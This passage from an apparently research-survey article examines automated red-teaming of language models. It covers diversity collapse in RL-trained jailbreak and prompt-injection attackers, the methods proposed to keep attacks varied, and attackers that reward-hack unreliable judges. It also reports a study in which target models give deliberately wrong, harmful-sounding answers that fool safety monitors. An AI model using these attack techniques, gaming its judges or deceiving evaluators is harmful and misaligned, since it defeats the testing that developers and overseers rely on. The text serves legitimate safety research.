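*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for prompt injections. Task details such as email addresses and account numbers can dominate a comparison of two full texts and hide that both divert the agent in the same way. Wen and colleagues' attacker, RL-Hammer, could satisfy a reward for varied text by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that distance between encoded texts doesn't guarantee variety in attack style or type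 of harm.

Attack diversity retention compares only attacks on the same goal, partly because differences in subject between goals could otherwise make a set of attacks look varied. Comparing within goals doesn't remove the effect of length, however. In Tava's first run, the average attack grew from 217 to 410 characters, and the encoder placed longer attacks closer together even before training.

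When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, final retention in the first study rose from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. In the second study, it rose from 0.55 to 0.68 for co-training, from 0.52 to 0.57 for the frozen defender, and from 0.71 to 0.84 for the half-rate run. Length might therefore explain about half the apparent narrowing in the half-rate run, but only a small part of it with the frozen defender. These corrections are rough because most late attacks fell into the longest group.

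Different measures can also give opposite results. Tava counted the three-word sequences shared by attacks on the same goal and found almost no change during training, but the attacks shared so few at the start that this measure had little room to show narrowing. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategy labels became more even while attacks with the same label grew more alike. A tester who wants to cover many tactics might consider that progress, but one who wants many versions of each tactic would not.

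He and colleagues tried to measure strategy more directly. They had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. A program then reduced these descriptions to a smaller set of recurring components. Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the components explained injections from a separate attack method. The ratings should rise during training if the attacker keeps finding strategies that the other method also uses.

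RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 against one small model and 0.35 against another. The score of PISmith, a similar attacker, stopped rising or drifted down after early training. The attacker built by He and colleagues, which earns extra reward for new strategies, reached about 0.60 and 0.77, so higher scores were possible on this test.

This is better evidence about strategy than a comparison of wording, but it depends on the judgement of language models. It also measures attackers against a single outside method, so an attacker would get no credit for finding strategies that method lacks. The attacker from He and colleagues also had an advantage, because its reward used a version of the same score.

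Because there is no agreed measure of diversity, it helps to read the attacks themselves. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes sample injections alongside its diversity scores for this reason. A tester could take random samples from the start and end of training and sort the attacks by the weakness each one exploits.

### A decision that becomes a constant

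Reinforcement learning can also narrow an attacker's choices within a conversation. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that reads the target's latest reply before each message after the first, and either continues or ends the conversation. It should stop once the target has given a harmful answer and continue otherwise.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker's decision to stop or continue the conversation became the same every time within one or two updates and never varied again. Some attackers always stopped after one message, and others always continued to the limit. Two runs that differed only in random seed ended in opposite ways. Penalising long conversations or rewarding correct decisions did not reliably prevent this.

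Feng and colleagues give three reasons:

- The starting model makes the decision badly. It often stops after a refusal and carries on after the target has complied, so early training discourages its choices before it has learned better ones.
- Once the model stops making one of the two choices, no reward can bring that choice back, because reinforcement learning only scores what the model actually does.
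- GRPO combines everything into a comparison with other attempts. Whether to stop depends only on the target's last reply, and the much stronger signal about whether the attack succeeded can drown this out.

The second reason also applies to attacks. Training can't revive a style that the attacker has stopped using, even if the defender has since become vulnerable to it. The stopping decision collapses much faster, probably because it has only two options.

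Feng and colleagues kept the attacker from always making the same choice by training its decision to stop or continue separately, with the correct choice supplied for each reply. The attacker recognised success with up to 92% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of cases where it should stop and continue. Always making the same choice would score 50%. An attacker that always stops sends only one message, while one that always continues wastes messages and may push a target that has already complied back into refusing.

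### What repetition costs

A tester may not notice the collapse, because the usual success rates don't show it. By the end of each of Tava's six runs, at least one of eight attacks succeeded for each test goal. That 100% success rate could mean that the attacker had found many weaknesses or that one trick worked for every goal.

An attacker that repeats itself can also mislead a developer after a fix. If most of its attacks exploit one weakness, fixing that weakness could sharply lower the success rate and make the target look much safer, even though the attacker may have stopped writing other attacks that would still work. A narrow attacker is still useful for finding out whether a target can be broken at all, since a criminal needs only one method, but it is much less useful for listing what to fix.

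Repetition also narrows what a defender learns. In the co-training run from Tava's second study, fiction and hypotheticals rose from 16% to 56% of the attacks used to train the defender over its first six updates. In the last five updates, the defender favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did on every training pair that Tava checked. Yet between 57% and 65% of the attacker's new attempts succeeded in the last four rounds. Each defender update was small, so more training might have stopped more of these attempts.

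Training on a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't necessarily produce a more robust defender. He et al. trained defenders on injections from RL-Hammer and PISmith, using two models and two training methods. PISmith had succeeded on more of the training tasks in all four comparisons, but its injections produced the less robust defender in three of them. In the comparison with the largest gap, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks after training on PISmith's injections and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. The other differences were only one or two of the 40 test tasks.

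## Methods for keeping attacks varied

Rewarding an attacker model only for success gives it no incentive to produce more than one good attack. Developers have tried to encourage variety by changing the reward, the training objective or the randomness of the attacker's output. The hard part is defining what counts as a different attack, because the model tends to learn the easiest way to satisfy any definition.

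### Three methods from 2024

Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues published in 2024, adds a bonus for novelty. The training program stores the attacker's earlier attacks and compares each new one with them. In simplified form, the reward is

$$R(a) = S(a) + \lambda N(a)$$

*S(a)* is the judge's score for attack *a*, *N(a)* grows as the attack becomes less like the stored ones, and λ sets the weight given to novelty. The novelty bonus shrinks as the attacker repeats a trick, so a fresher but less reliable attack eventually gets a higher total. If λ is 0.5, a stale attack that always works gets a total of 1, the same as a completely new one that works half the time. However, a completely new attack gets 0.5 even if it never works, which is an obvious weakness of the formula.

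Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues, appeared in the same year and doesn't train an attacker. It stores attacks in a grid, with attack styles along one side and topics along the other. An ordinary language model rewrites a stored attack to fit a particular cell, and the new version replaces the attack already in that cell if it works better. Each attack competes only with others of the same style and topic, so one strong attack can't displace all the others. But someone has to choose the styles and topics in advance, and the search is limited to those choices. Kwon and colleagues add that it is often hard to find strong attacks with such methods, because they rely on how well a model that hasn't been trained to attack follows instructions.

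*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* describes OpenAI's two-part method. First, a language model produces thousands of goals, either by inventing them or by rewriting requests that human red-teamers had sent to Anthropic's models. For each goal, it also writes a criterion for the judge, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise every day. The attacker then has to meet many different goals, so repeating one request shouldn't be enough.

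It could still use a single favourite style. To prevent this, the researchers had the attacker write five attacks in a row on each goal. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and whether they had worked, and it earned more for an attack unlike any of them:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \mathrm{sim}(s_t, s_T)$$

*s_T* encodes the style of the newest attack, *s_t* encodes the style of an earlier one, and sim is their cosine similarity. To isolate style, the program takes an ordinary encoding of the attack and removes the part that the goals account for, so two attacks about car theft don't score as similar merely because both mention cars.

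The program multiplies the rewards for success, diversity and brevity. Ignoring brevity, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. The researchers included brevity because an attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

They compared these attackers on jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, training three copies of each. Higher diversity scores mean that the attacks' encodings lie further apart:

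| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, rewarded for any difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, rewarded for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The curiosity bonus made attacks slightly more varied, but the success rate differed widely between copies of the attacker, and the researchers still found the attacks fairly uniform when they read them. OpenAI's attackers did better. None of these attackers produced attacks as varied as the prompted model's, though that model hardly ever succeeded.

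These success rates overstate how well the attacks worked, because they count any reply that a general moderation filter flagged. When the researchers checked whether the reply met the specific goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker trained on varied goals alone and 3% for the two that wrote series of attacks. The training reward had averaged the filter's score with a goal-specific one, and the attackers had learned to elicit replies that the filter would flag, largely regardless of the goal.

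This shortcut didn't exist for prompt injections, where the goal-specific criterion was the only test of success. There, the attacker rewarded for style succeeded 35% of the time with a style diversity of 0.62, compared with 2% and 0.78 for the prompted model. So the method can produce varied attacks that work, though they are less varied than the prompted model's, if the judge checks whether each attack achieved its goal.

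### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach changes the training objective so that the best possible attacker uses a variety of attacks. Suppose only two attacks work, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. A reward maximiser learns to use only the first, because the second earns 0.3 less. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to produce each attack in proportion to its reward, so it uses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Its average reward is 0.78, which is 0.12 lower than the maximiser's.

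In symbols, the target is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{R(a)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} R(a')$$

where *Z* is the total reward of every attack the model could possibly write. Nobody can add that up, so earlier GFlowNet attackers learned an estimate of *Z* during training. Kwon and colleagues say that poor estimates made training unstable and let the attacker collapse anyway.

Their Stable-GFlowNet, from May 2026, avoids *Z* by comparing attacks in pairs. Its loss for two attacks is

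$$L(a_1, a_2) = \left[\log\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_2)} - \log\frac{R(a_1)}{R(a_2)}\right]^2$$

Dividing one probability by the other cancels *Z*. In the example, the first attack should be 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as common as the second. If the attacker writes the first nine times as often as the second, the loss is (log 9 − log 1.5)² = 3.2, and training shifts probability to the second attack until the ratio is 1.5. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero only when every attack has the correct probability.

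Unreliable rewards were another problem. A toxicity classifier may give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and there are far more gibberish strings than sentences, so an attacker that samples in proportion to reward could generate mostly nonsense. Without protection against this, neither the older GFlowNet nor the new one found any successful attacks. Keeping the attacker close to a reference model, much as a KL penalty does, allowed the new version to find 20 distinct successful attacks. Rejecting only attacks whose least likely tokens were too improbable raised the number to 108. It reached 121 when training also ignored pairs with nearly equal rewards, since small differences may be noise.

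Kwon and colleagues then compared several methods, using 1,024 attacks from each against Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model. A program grouped successful attacks with similar encodings and counted the groups:

| Attacker | Distinct successful attacks | Success rate per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, success only | 3 | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning with curiosity bonus | 4 | 37% |
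| Earlier GFlowNet | 18 | 94% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 93% |

Jailbreak-R1 had not been trained against this target, so its low success rate isn't a fair measure of the method. The comparison between the two GFlowNets is more informative. Stable-GFlowNet found over seven times as many distinct attacks as the older method, with almost the same success rate. Kwon and colleagues also fine-tuned the target to refuse one method's attacks and then tried the other's. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% of the time against a target trained on the older method's attacks, while the older method succeeded only 0.03% of the time in the reverse case. Stable-GFlowNet had apparently covered nearly all the attacks the older method could find.

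Stable-GFlowNet's lead mostly shrank on models it hadn't trained against. It found 35 distinct attacks on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 31 for Rainbow Teaming, and 90 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, compared with 78 for a model simply prompted with some examples.

Two features of the method also limit what the count of 134 means. The attacker chooses its own subject, so the same trick applied to theft and to forgery may count twice. The objective also assigns proportional shares to texts rather than to strategies, so if one strategy can be worded in a thousand ways and an equally good one in only ten, a perfect proportional sampler will use the first a hundred times as often.

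### More random words, same few strategies

The KL penalty is the usual guard against collapse, but Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, argue that it can't do the job for an attacker. They split it into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*H(π)* is the attacker's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is. Because of the minus sign, higher entropy reduces the penalty, which favours variety. The second part is the cross-entropy, which is large when the attacker produces text that the reference model would rarely produce. The reference is usually a general assistant that doesn't produce effective attacks, so this part discourages the attacker from producing them.

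Suppose the reference model would write a certain attack once in a million attempts. An attacker that writes only this attack has zero entropy and a cross-entropy of 13.8. With a weight of 0.1, its penalty is 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1 for success. Splitting its attempts evenly among a thousand equally unlikely attacks would halve the penalty to 0.69. But it could cut the penalty to zero by going back to what the reference model writes, which almost always fails.

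The argument is weaker when the reference has already learned from example attacks, as it had in Perez and colleagues' work, because known attacks may be a reasonable place to search.

PISmith drops the KL penalty and keeps only an entropy bonus. With a constant bonus, the attacker would be rewarded for little besides randomness early in training, when successes are rare, and would drift into incoherent text. PISmith therefore applies the bonus only when entropy falls below a cap. The bonus is strongest when nearly every attack fails, and it drops to a tenth of its maximum once half succeed. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of rare successes by up to five.

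Yin and colleagues tested these changes against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The success rates are averages over 13 sets of tasks, with one attempt counted at a time:

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| PISmith without extra weight on successes | 57% |
| Full PISmith | 87% |

The entropy bonus clearly helped the attacker find something that worked, but that is different from keeping many attacks in use afterwards. As He and colleagues point out, the bonus is smallest just when the attacker has found a working strategy and has the strongest incentive to repeat it.

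Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether controlling entropy would keep attacks varied. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps each. The first had no entropy control. The second used a version of PISmith's bonus, applied to the first five tokens of an attack because the opening tends to set the strategy. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel out.

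| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance between encodings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied on both measures but lowered success by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the output incoherent. OPEFO kept entropy steady without hurting success, but it hardly changed the attacks.

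Reading samples gave a clearer picture than the scores. With no remedy, or with OPEFO, the attacker's prompts almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the entropy bonus, the pretexts also included making a documentary, running a training course and working as a consultant. All of them were innocent fictional or professional reasons for making the same request.

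Entropy per token measures how widely the attacker's predictions for its next token are spread. It can be fairly high even if every attack is about a novelist, as long as details vary, such as whether the novelist's hero is a hacker or a detective. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that restoring real variety probably requires a reward based on strategy or meaning. They also suggest giving the attacker several different strategy instructions during training, which would be simpler, but they didn't try it.

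### Rewarding neglected strategies

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety at two levels. Its attacker writes a whole series of messages in advance. A language model then labels each message with whichever of seven broad strategies it uses, such as gradual escalation or role-play. The model has to quote the words that justify each label, and the program discards labels whose quotation doesn't appear in the message.

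The first reward favours strategies that other attempts at the same goal neglect. If *p_k* is strategy *k*'s share of the labels in one conversation and *p̄_k* is its average share in the group, the main part of the reward is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log \bar{p}_k$$

Suppose the group uses gradual escalation 80% of the time and role-play 20%. A conversation that uses only role-play scores −log 0.2 = 1.61, while one that uses only escalation scores −log 0.8 = 0.22. If role-play becomes the more common tactic, escalation will score higher.

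An attacker could satisfy this reward with seven fixed templates, one for each strategy. The second reward therefore compares the content of each attack with that of the others in its group and of attacks from recent training steps. Like OpenAI's 2024 method, it first removes the goal from the encodings, because comparing unprocessed encodings mostly measures similarity of subject. In one test by Song and colleagues, changing an attack's strategy while keeping its goal lowered the average similarity only from 0.72 to 0.65, but changing the goal while keeping the strategy lowered it to 0.35.

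Both rewards apply only when an attack is already fairly effective, which closes the loophole in the curiosity bonus. Song and colleagues tested each part of the design with five attacks on each of 30 goals. Lowering the effectiveness threshold to zero gave the most varied attacks, but the success rate for a single attempt fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. Removing only the content reward lowered the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.18, while removing only the strategy reward lowered it to 0.24.

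Song and colleagues counted strategies using another group's dictionary of 397 fine-grained strategies, which kept the count independent of the training reward. They compared equal numbers of successful attacks, since a method with more successes would naturally show more strategies. The strongest baseline was SEMA. CoFiBreak's successful attacks used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA's against GPT-5 mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. CoFiBreak's attacker had trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

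Variety also seems to have helped the attacks transfer, though not to every model. With ten tries per goal, CoFiBreak succeeded on 71% of AdvBench goals against Claude Opus 4.6, while the next-best method succeeded on 36%. Against GPT-5 mini, CoFiBreak succeeded on 20% and SEMA on 27%. The most successful strategies also differed across the three commercial models. A narrow attacker whose strategies work best on one model could therefore make another look safer than it is.

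PIPETTE, which He and colleagues published in November 2026, has no fixed list. Instead, it turns their measure of strategy into a reward. The components that the program extracts from descriptions of successful injections form a dictionary, which it finds by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_1$$

The columns of *X* are the encoded descriptions, the columns of *D* are the components, and Γ records how much of each component goes into each description. The first term measures how badly the components reproduce the descriptions. The second favours using few components per description, which makes the components more likely to correspond to recognisable strategies.

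The score from 0 to 1 for how fully the dictionary explains a new injection then sets the bonus:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{explained})$$

A successful attack earns no bonus if the dictionary explains it completely, and a bonus of 0.75 if the dictionary explains it with a score of 0.25. Failed attacks earn no bonus, however unusual they are.

The program rebuilds the dictionary at intervals, keeping the old descriptions and adding new ones only if the existing components explain them poorly. If the program never updated the dictionary, the attacker could find one new strategy and collect the bonus for it indefinitely. If it dropped the old descriptions, the attacker could earn the bonus repeatedly by rotating through the same few strategies.

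The search for new strategies didn't reduce PIPETTE's success. During training, it succeeded at least once on 70.5% of tasks against a small Qwen model and 41.1% against a Llama model. PISmith succeeded on 68.8% and 27.3%, and RL-Hammer on 33.4% and 25.2%. PIPETTE also uses a version of PISmith's entropy bonus, so its success isn't due to the strategy reward alone. Still, the results suggest that a developer can get varied attacks without giving up successful ones, at least against models of this size.

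### What a list of strategies can miss

People wrote Rainbow Teaming's list of styles and CoFiBreak's seven categories, so both include only strategies those people knew. Several of CoFiBreak's categories, including gradual escalation and demands for a particular format, also appear in Scale AI's list of human tactics. An attacker rewarded for covering such a list may become good at using strategies people have already thought of.

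CoFiBreak's list restricts the search less than Rainbow Teaming's grid does. A conversation that the labelling model can't classify gets neither a bonus nor a penalty for its strategy, and it can still earn rewards for success and unusual content. At most 1.17% of conversations in the main training run were unclassifiable. Either the attacker rarely left the known categories, or the categories are so broad that almost anything fits one of them.

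The count includes only strategies in the 397-entry dictionary, so CoFiBreak's figures of 1.6 to 2.0 show that it uses more known strategies than SEMA, but not whether it found any new ones.

PIPETTE avoids part of this problem by building its dictionary from attacks that worked, but it still needs a language model to describe each strategy. If that model describes a new strategy in familiar terms, the attacker gets little or no bonus for it, and the scores won't show the mistake.

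It is also unclear whether any of these methods matches the variety of human attacks. The clearest match is still the 2022 attacker from Perez and colleagues, but only when it was trained with a fairly strong KL penalty.

Developers of the newer methods have mostly compared them with other programs. The test of strategies by He and colleagues comes closest to a comparison with human work, because its outside method was ChatInject, a set of prewritten injections that other researchers designed. PIPETTE scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on that test, so it does not fully explain even this one family of attacks.

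Song and colleagues already have a suitable way of counting jailbreak strategies. Researchers could have skilled people and a trained attacker work on the same goals and targets, then label the strategies in an equal number of successful attacks from each. They would need to read the attacks that fit no label, since those are the most likely to be new. The strategies that only one side used would be more informative than the totals, because a developer could use them to see which attacks still have to come from people.

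## Attacks that earn reward without a real failure

Comparing the strategies in attacks judged successful is useful only if those attacks really succeeded. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, training reinforces an attack that found no failure in the target.

### When most successes are false

Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 attacks on a strong target and only 1% of them work. The judge passes all 10 successes but also wrongly passes 5% of the 990 failures, or about 50. About five out of six rewarded attacks therefore failed, despite the judge's low error rate, because there are 99 failures for every success.

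*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on security testing with language models, gives the general formula. A judge's precision is the share of its reported successes that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,h}{s\,h + (1-s)\,f}$$

Here *s* is the share of attacks that work, *h* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the example, precision is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495), or 17%. *Agentic Security* puts *h* at about 0.9 and *f* at about 0.3 for simple judges that look for telltale words in replies from modern models. With such a judge, precision is 75% if half the attacks work but only 3% if one in a hundred does, so a reported success is less likely to be real as targets get stronger.

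False successes do the most damage when they are concentrated in one kind of attack. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 10 real successes and 50 false ones. If the judge's mistakes were spread evenly across all attacks, every failed attack would have the same 5% chance of a reward, and training would still tend to favour the attacks that really work. But if all 50 false successes come from 100 attacks in one style, which never works but fools the judge half the time, only about 1% of the other 900 attacks earn a reward. Training then pushes the attacker towards the useless style. If that style grows to 900 of every 1,000 attacks, the reported success rate rises from 6% to about 45%, while real successes fall from 10 to about 1.

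An experiment outside red teaming suggests how often a model has to stumble on a flaw in its judge before it learns to exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train models on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They deliberately built one judge to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the result. One model began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers, less than 1% of everything the model had written by then. Another model produced only 5 unboxed answers in a full run of 76,800 and never learned to exploit the flaw.

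### Ways to earn an undeserved reward

The most direct way for an attacker to earn reward without a real failure is to trigger the judge's false positives. *Agentic Security* describes a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, because the judge only searched for that phrase. An attacker trained with that judge could earn reward by writing requests that the target tends to quote when it refuses.

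NVIDIA's researchers saw something similar in attackers they trained themselves. Before building the attacker that accepts goals in plain language, they trained attackers on one goal at a time, with garak's detectors as judges. One goal was to make the target write malware. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* explains that the detector checked only whether the reply contained code, because whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security-related script, which often drew some code and earned the full reward. When the attacker's instructions included an example attack, it sometimes learned just to repeat the example.

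An attacker may also end up pursuing an easier or milder goal. OpenAI's 2024 jailbreak attackers learned to set off a moderation filter while mostly ignoring the goals they had been given. In another of NVIDIA's experiments, the goal was to make the target output control codes for a computer terminal. Some of these codes can switch hardware ports on and off, but the detector also accepted codes that only change the colour of text. The target's output of accepted codes was a failure of a sort, but much less serious than the one a tester would worry about.

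Attackers sometimes write the harmful content themselves, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a common problem in training multi-turn attackers. Suppose a pupil writes out the answer to question 4 and asks the homework tutor to correct the spelling. The tutor's reply contains the answer, so a judge that reads only the reply might count the attack as a success, even though the pupil already had the answer.

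Finally, the target may give an answer that sounds harmful but is useless or false. The tutor might give the pupil a wrong answer to question 4, either because it doesn't know the right one or is misleading the pupil. The evidence for this form of reward hacking comes mainly from studies of targets and judges, while the other forms have all appeared in trained attackers.

### People check the judge's successes

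*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks on four open models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then checked thousands of replies that the StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful, rating each from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more, which includes partial compliance, counted as harmful.

The paper gives two totals for these labels, 6,442 and 6,642. The second is probably right, because it equals the 2,370 labels from the researchers plus the 4,272 from paid labellers. The paper lists 1,437 of the replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but seems to swap the percentages, printing 78% for the harmful replies and 22% for the harmless ones. The counts fit its remark that replies become less common as the ratings rise. If the counts are correct, only about 22% of StrongREJECT's supposed successes were real. This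 figure doesn't apply to attacks in general, because the researchers labelled different numbers of replies from each attack and model.

They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). One of the four was the HarmBench classifier, which Bullwinkel and colleagues used for their final tests. When the attack was just the plain request, the classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

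A stricter or looser threshold wouldn't have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless reply from Llama, a judge named JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

These judges would do much better on an ordinary mix of replies, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the obvious refusals. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports 93% agreement between a judge and a human on 200 replies when both used success criteria written for each attack. The judge wrongly passed 10 replies and missed 4 successes. But the hard cases matter most in training, since an attacker earns rewards from the replies that get past the first judge. A second judge like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would catch few of the first one's mistakes.

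### Attacks that use the judge's signal

None of the five attacks trains an attacker model, but they use the judge to different degrees:

| Attack | What it does | Use of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the plain request, several times if needed | None during the attack |
| GCG | Adjusts added text to make the target likelier to start by agreeing | None during the attack |
| PAIR | Has a language model revise the attack after each reply | Classed as none, but described as using a judge's feedback |
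| Best-of-N | Tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions | Picks the reply most likely to be harmful |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Adjusts added text as GCG does | Uses the judge's verdicts to choose the changes |

Best-of-N gained the most from the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards, partly because it makes so many tries. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, 10,000 tries will produce about ten false successes, and the chance of getting none is less than 1 in 20,000.

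GCG-REINFORCE is the closest of the five to a trained attacker, because the judge's verdicts guide its search. On Llama's replies, JailJudge did worst with this attack, at 48%, and best with ordinary GCG, at 64%. This would be expected if the search had found replies that are hard to judge, but the result covers only one judge and one target. Human ratings of harmfulness also stayed roughly level as the attacks were optimised for more rounds. This may be partly because people saw only replies that StrongREJECT had passed, which left less room for the ratings to rise.

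To correct a reported success rate, the researchers multiply it by the judge's precision. If an attack seems to succeed on 60% of goals and precision is 22%, the corrected rate is about 13%. This is too harsh when the judge has flagged several replies for the same goal, since only one of them has to be real. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses a formula that allows for this. With *K* flagged replies and a precision of *p*, the chance that at least one is real is

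$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

When the judge's precision is 22%, the chance that at least one flagged reply is a real success is 22% with one reply, 71% with five and 92% with ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. But these figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. A trained attacker that repeats itself may draw ten replies that fool the judge in the same way, which are hardly better evidence than one.

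An attack method guided by an unreliable judge can still find real failures. *All you need to break LLMs* tested IHO, which uses a judge's score to improve its attacks. Correcting for the judge's precision lowered IHO's success rate, especially against a target with strong defences. IHO still clearly beat the simpler method it was built on, because the judge was good enough to steer the search in roughly the right direction.

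### Targets that mislead the attacker

Some target models seem to produce false successes themselves. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within a model family, and more capable models were better at producing such answers. The answers fooled every output-only jailbreak monitor the researchers tested.

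A false answer may protect the public, since a criminal who follows it will fail. Panfilov and colleagues compare such an answer to a honeypot, a decoy that security teams set up to occupy intruders. But if one style of attack regularly draws convincing false answers, a judge that can't distinguish them from accurate ones will reward that style, and the attacker model may stop using styles that would have drawn accurate answers.

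*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a defence that deliberately misleads automated attackers. A language model writes harmless replies that look harmful, and revises them using an evaluator's reasoning, so that an automated attacker counts them as successes. A company testing a product with this defence could greatly overestimate how many dangerous answers the product gives.

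Whether a false answer is a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants the model to refuse would count it as one, but a developer who wants to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon would not. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct. The share of replies that would have helped a criminal may therefore be well below 22%.

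Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected dishonest answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its words. Developers have that access to their own models, so an outside tester who can only send queries can't use probes. Even a developer would need to be careful about including a probe's score in the attacker's reward, because the attacker might then learn to fool the probe as well.

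### Rewards that are harder to fool

One remedy is to multiply the parts of a reward instead of averaging them. OpenAI's 2024 attackers had an averaged reward, so a reply that scored 1 for moderation and 0 for the specific goal still earned 0.5. Multiplying would have given 0. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* mentions this alternative and calls reward hacking an open problem.

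AdvGRPO, the method from Bullwinkel and colleagues, does multiply. Its judge gives each reply three scores from 0 to 10, and the reward is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

where *a* measures how well the reply matches the goal, *c* how harmful it is and *d* how detailed it is. A detailed, harmful reply about the wrong subject has an *a* of 0 and earns nothing. The score for the attacker's own message works in the same way, so a message that abandons the goal earns almost nothing, however fluent it is.

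This formula can still reward an attack that draws a harmless reply. A reply that scores 10 for matching the goal, 10 for detail and 0 for harm earns 10 × (0 + 10)/200 = 0.5. If every other attack in the group draws a refusal, training will favour the attack that drew this reply. The judge might prevent this by giving a harmless reply a low score for matching the goal, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

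Bullwinkel and colleagues also use fixed rules. One sets the message score to zero if the attacker's message contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, because these suggest that the attacker is writing the harmful answer itself. An attacker could get around this rule by writing the answer in ordinary paragraphs. The rule also leaves the score for the target's reply unchanged, so the attacker may still earn some reward if the target repeats the attacker's text. Another rule gives the defender no reward if the goal is in English and more than 30% of the letters in its reply are non-Latin, since the defender could otherwise confuse the judge by switching languages.

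In attacker-only training, GPT-4.1 judges its own replies and may be poor at noticing problems in them. The final tests use the HarmBench classifier instead, so an attacker can't score well only because it has learned to fool GPT-4.1. But given that classifier's results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the reported rates of around 90% would be more convincing if people checked a hundred or so of the supposed successes.

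NVIDIA's researchers made the judge's instructions more specific by giving it five yes-or-no questions for each goal. They then found no significant reward hacking, and in the samples they read, the attacker no longer asked for unspecified scripts. They had also moved from one goal to many and given the attacker more detailed prompts, so the questions may not be the only reason for the improvement. No one rated the replies by hand, partly because judging the coding goals takes specialist knowledge.

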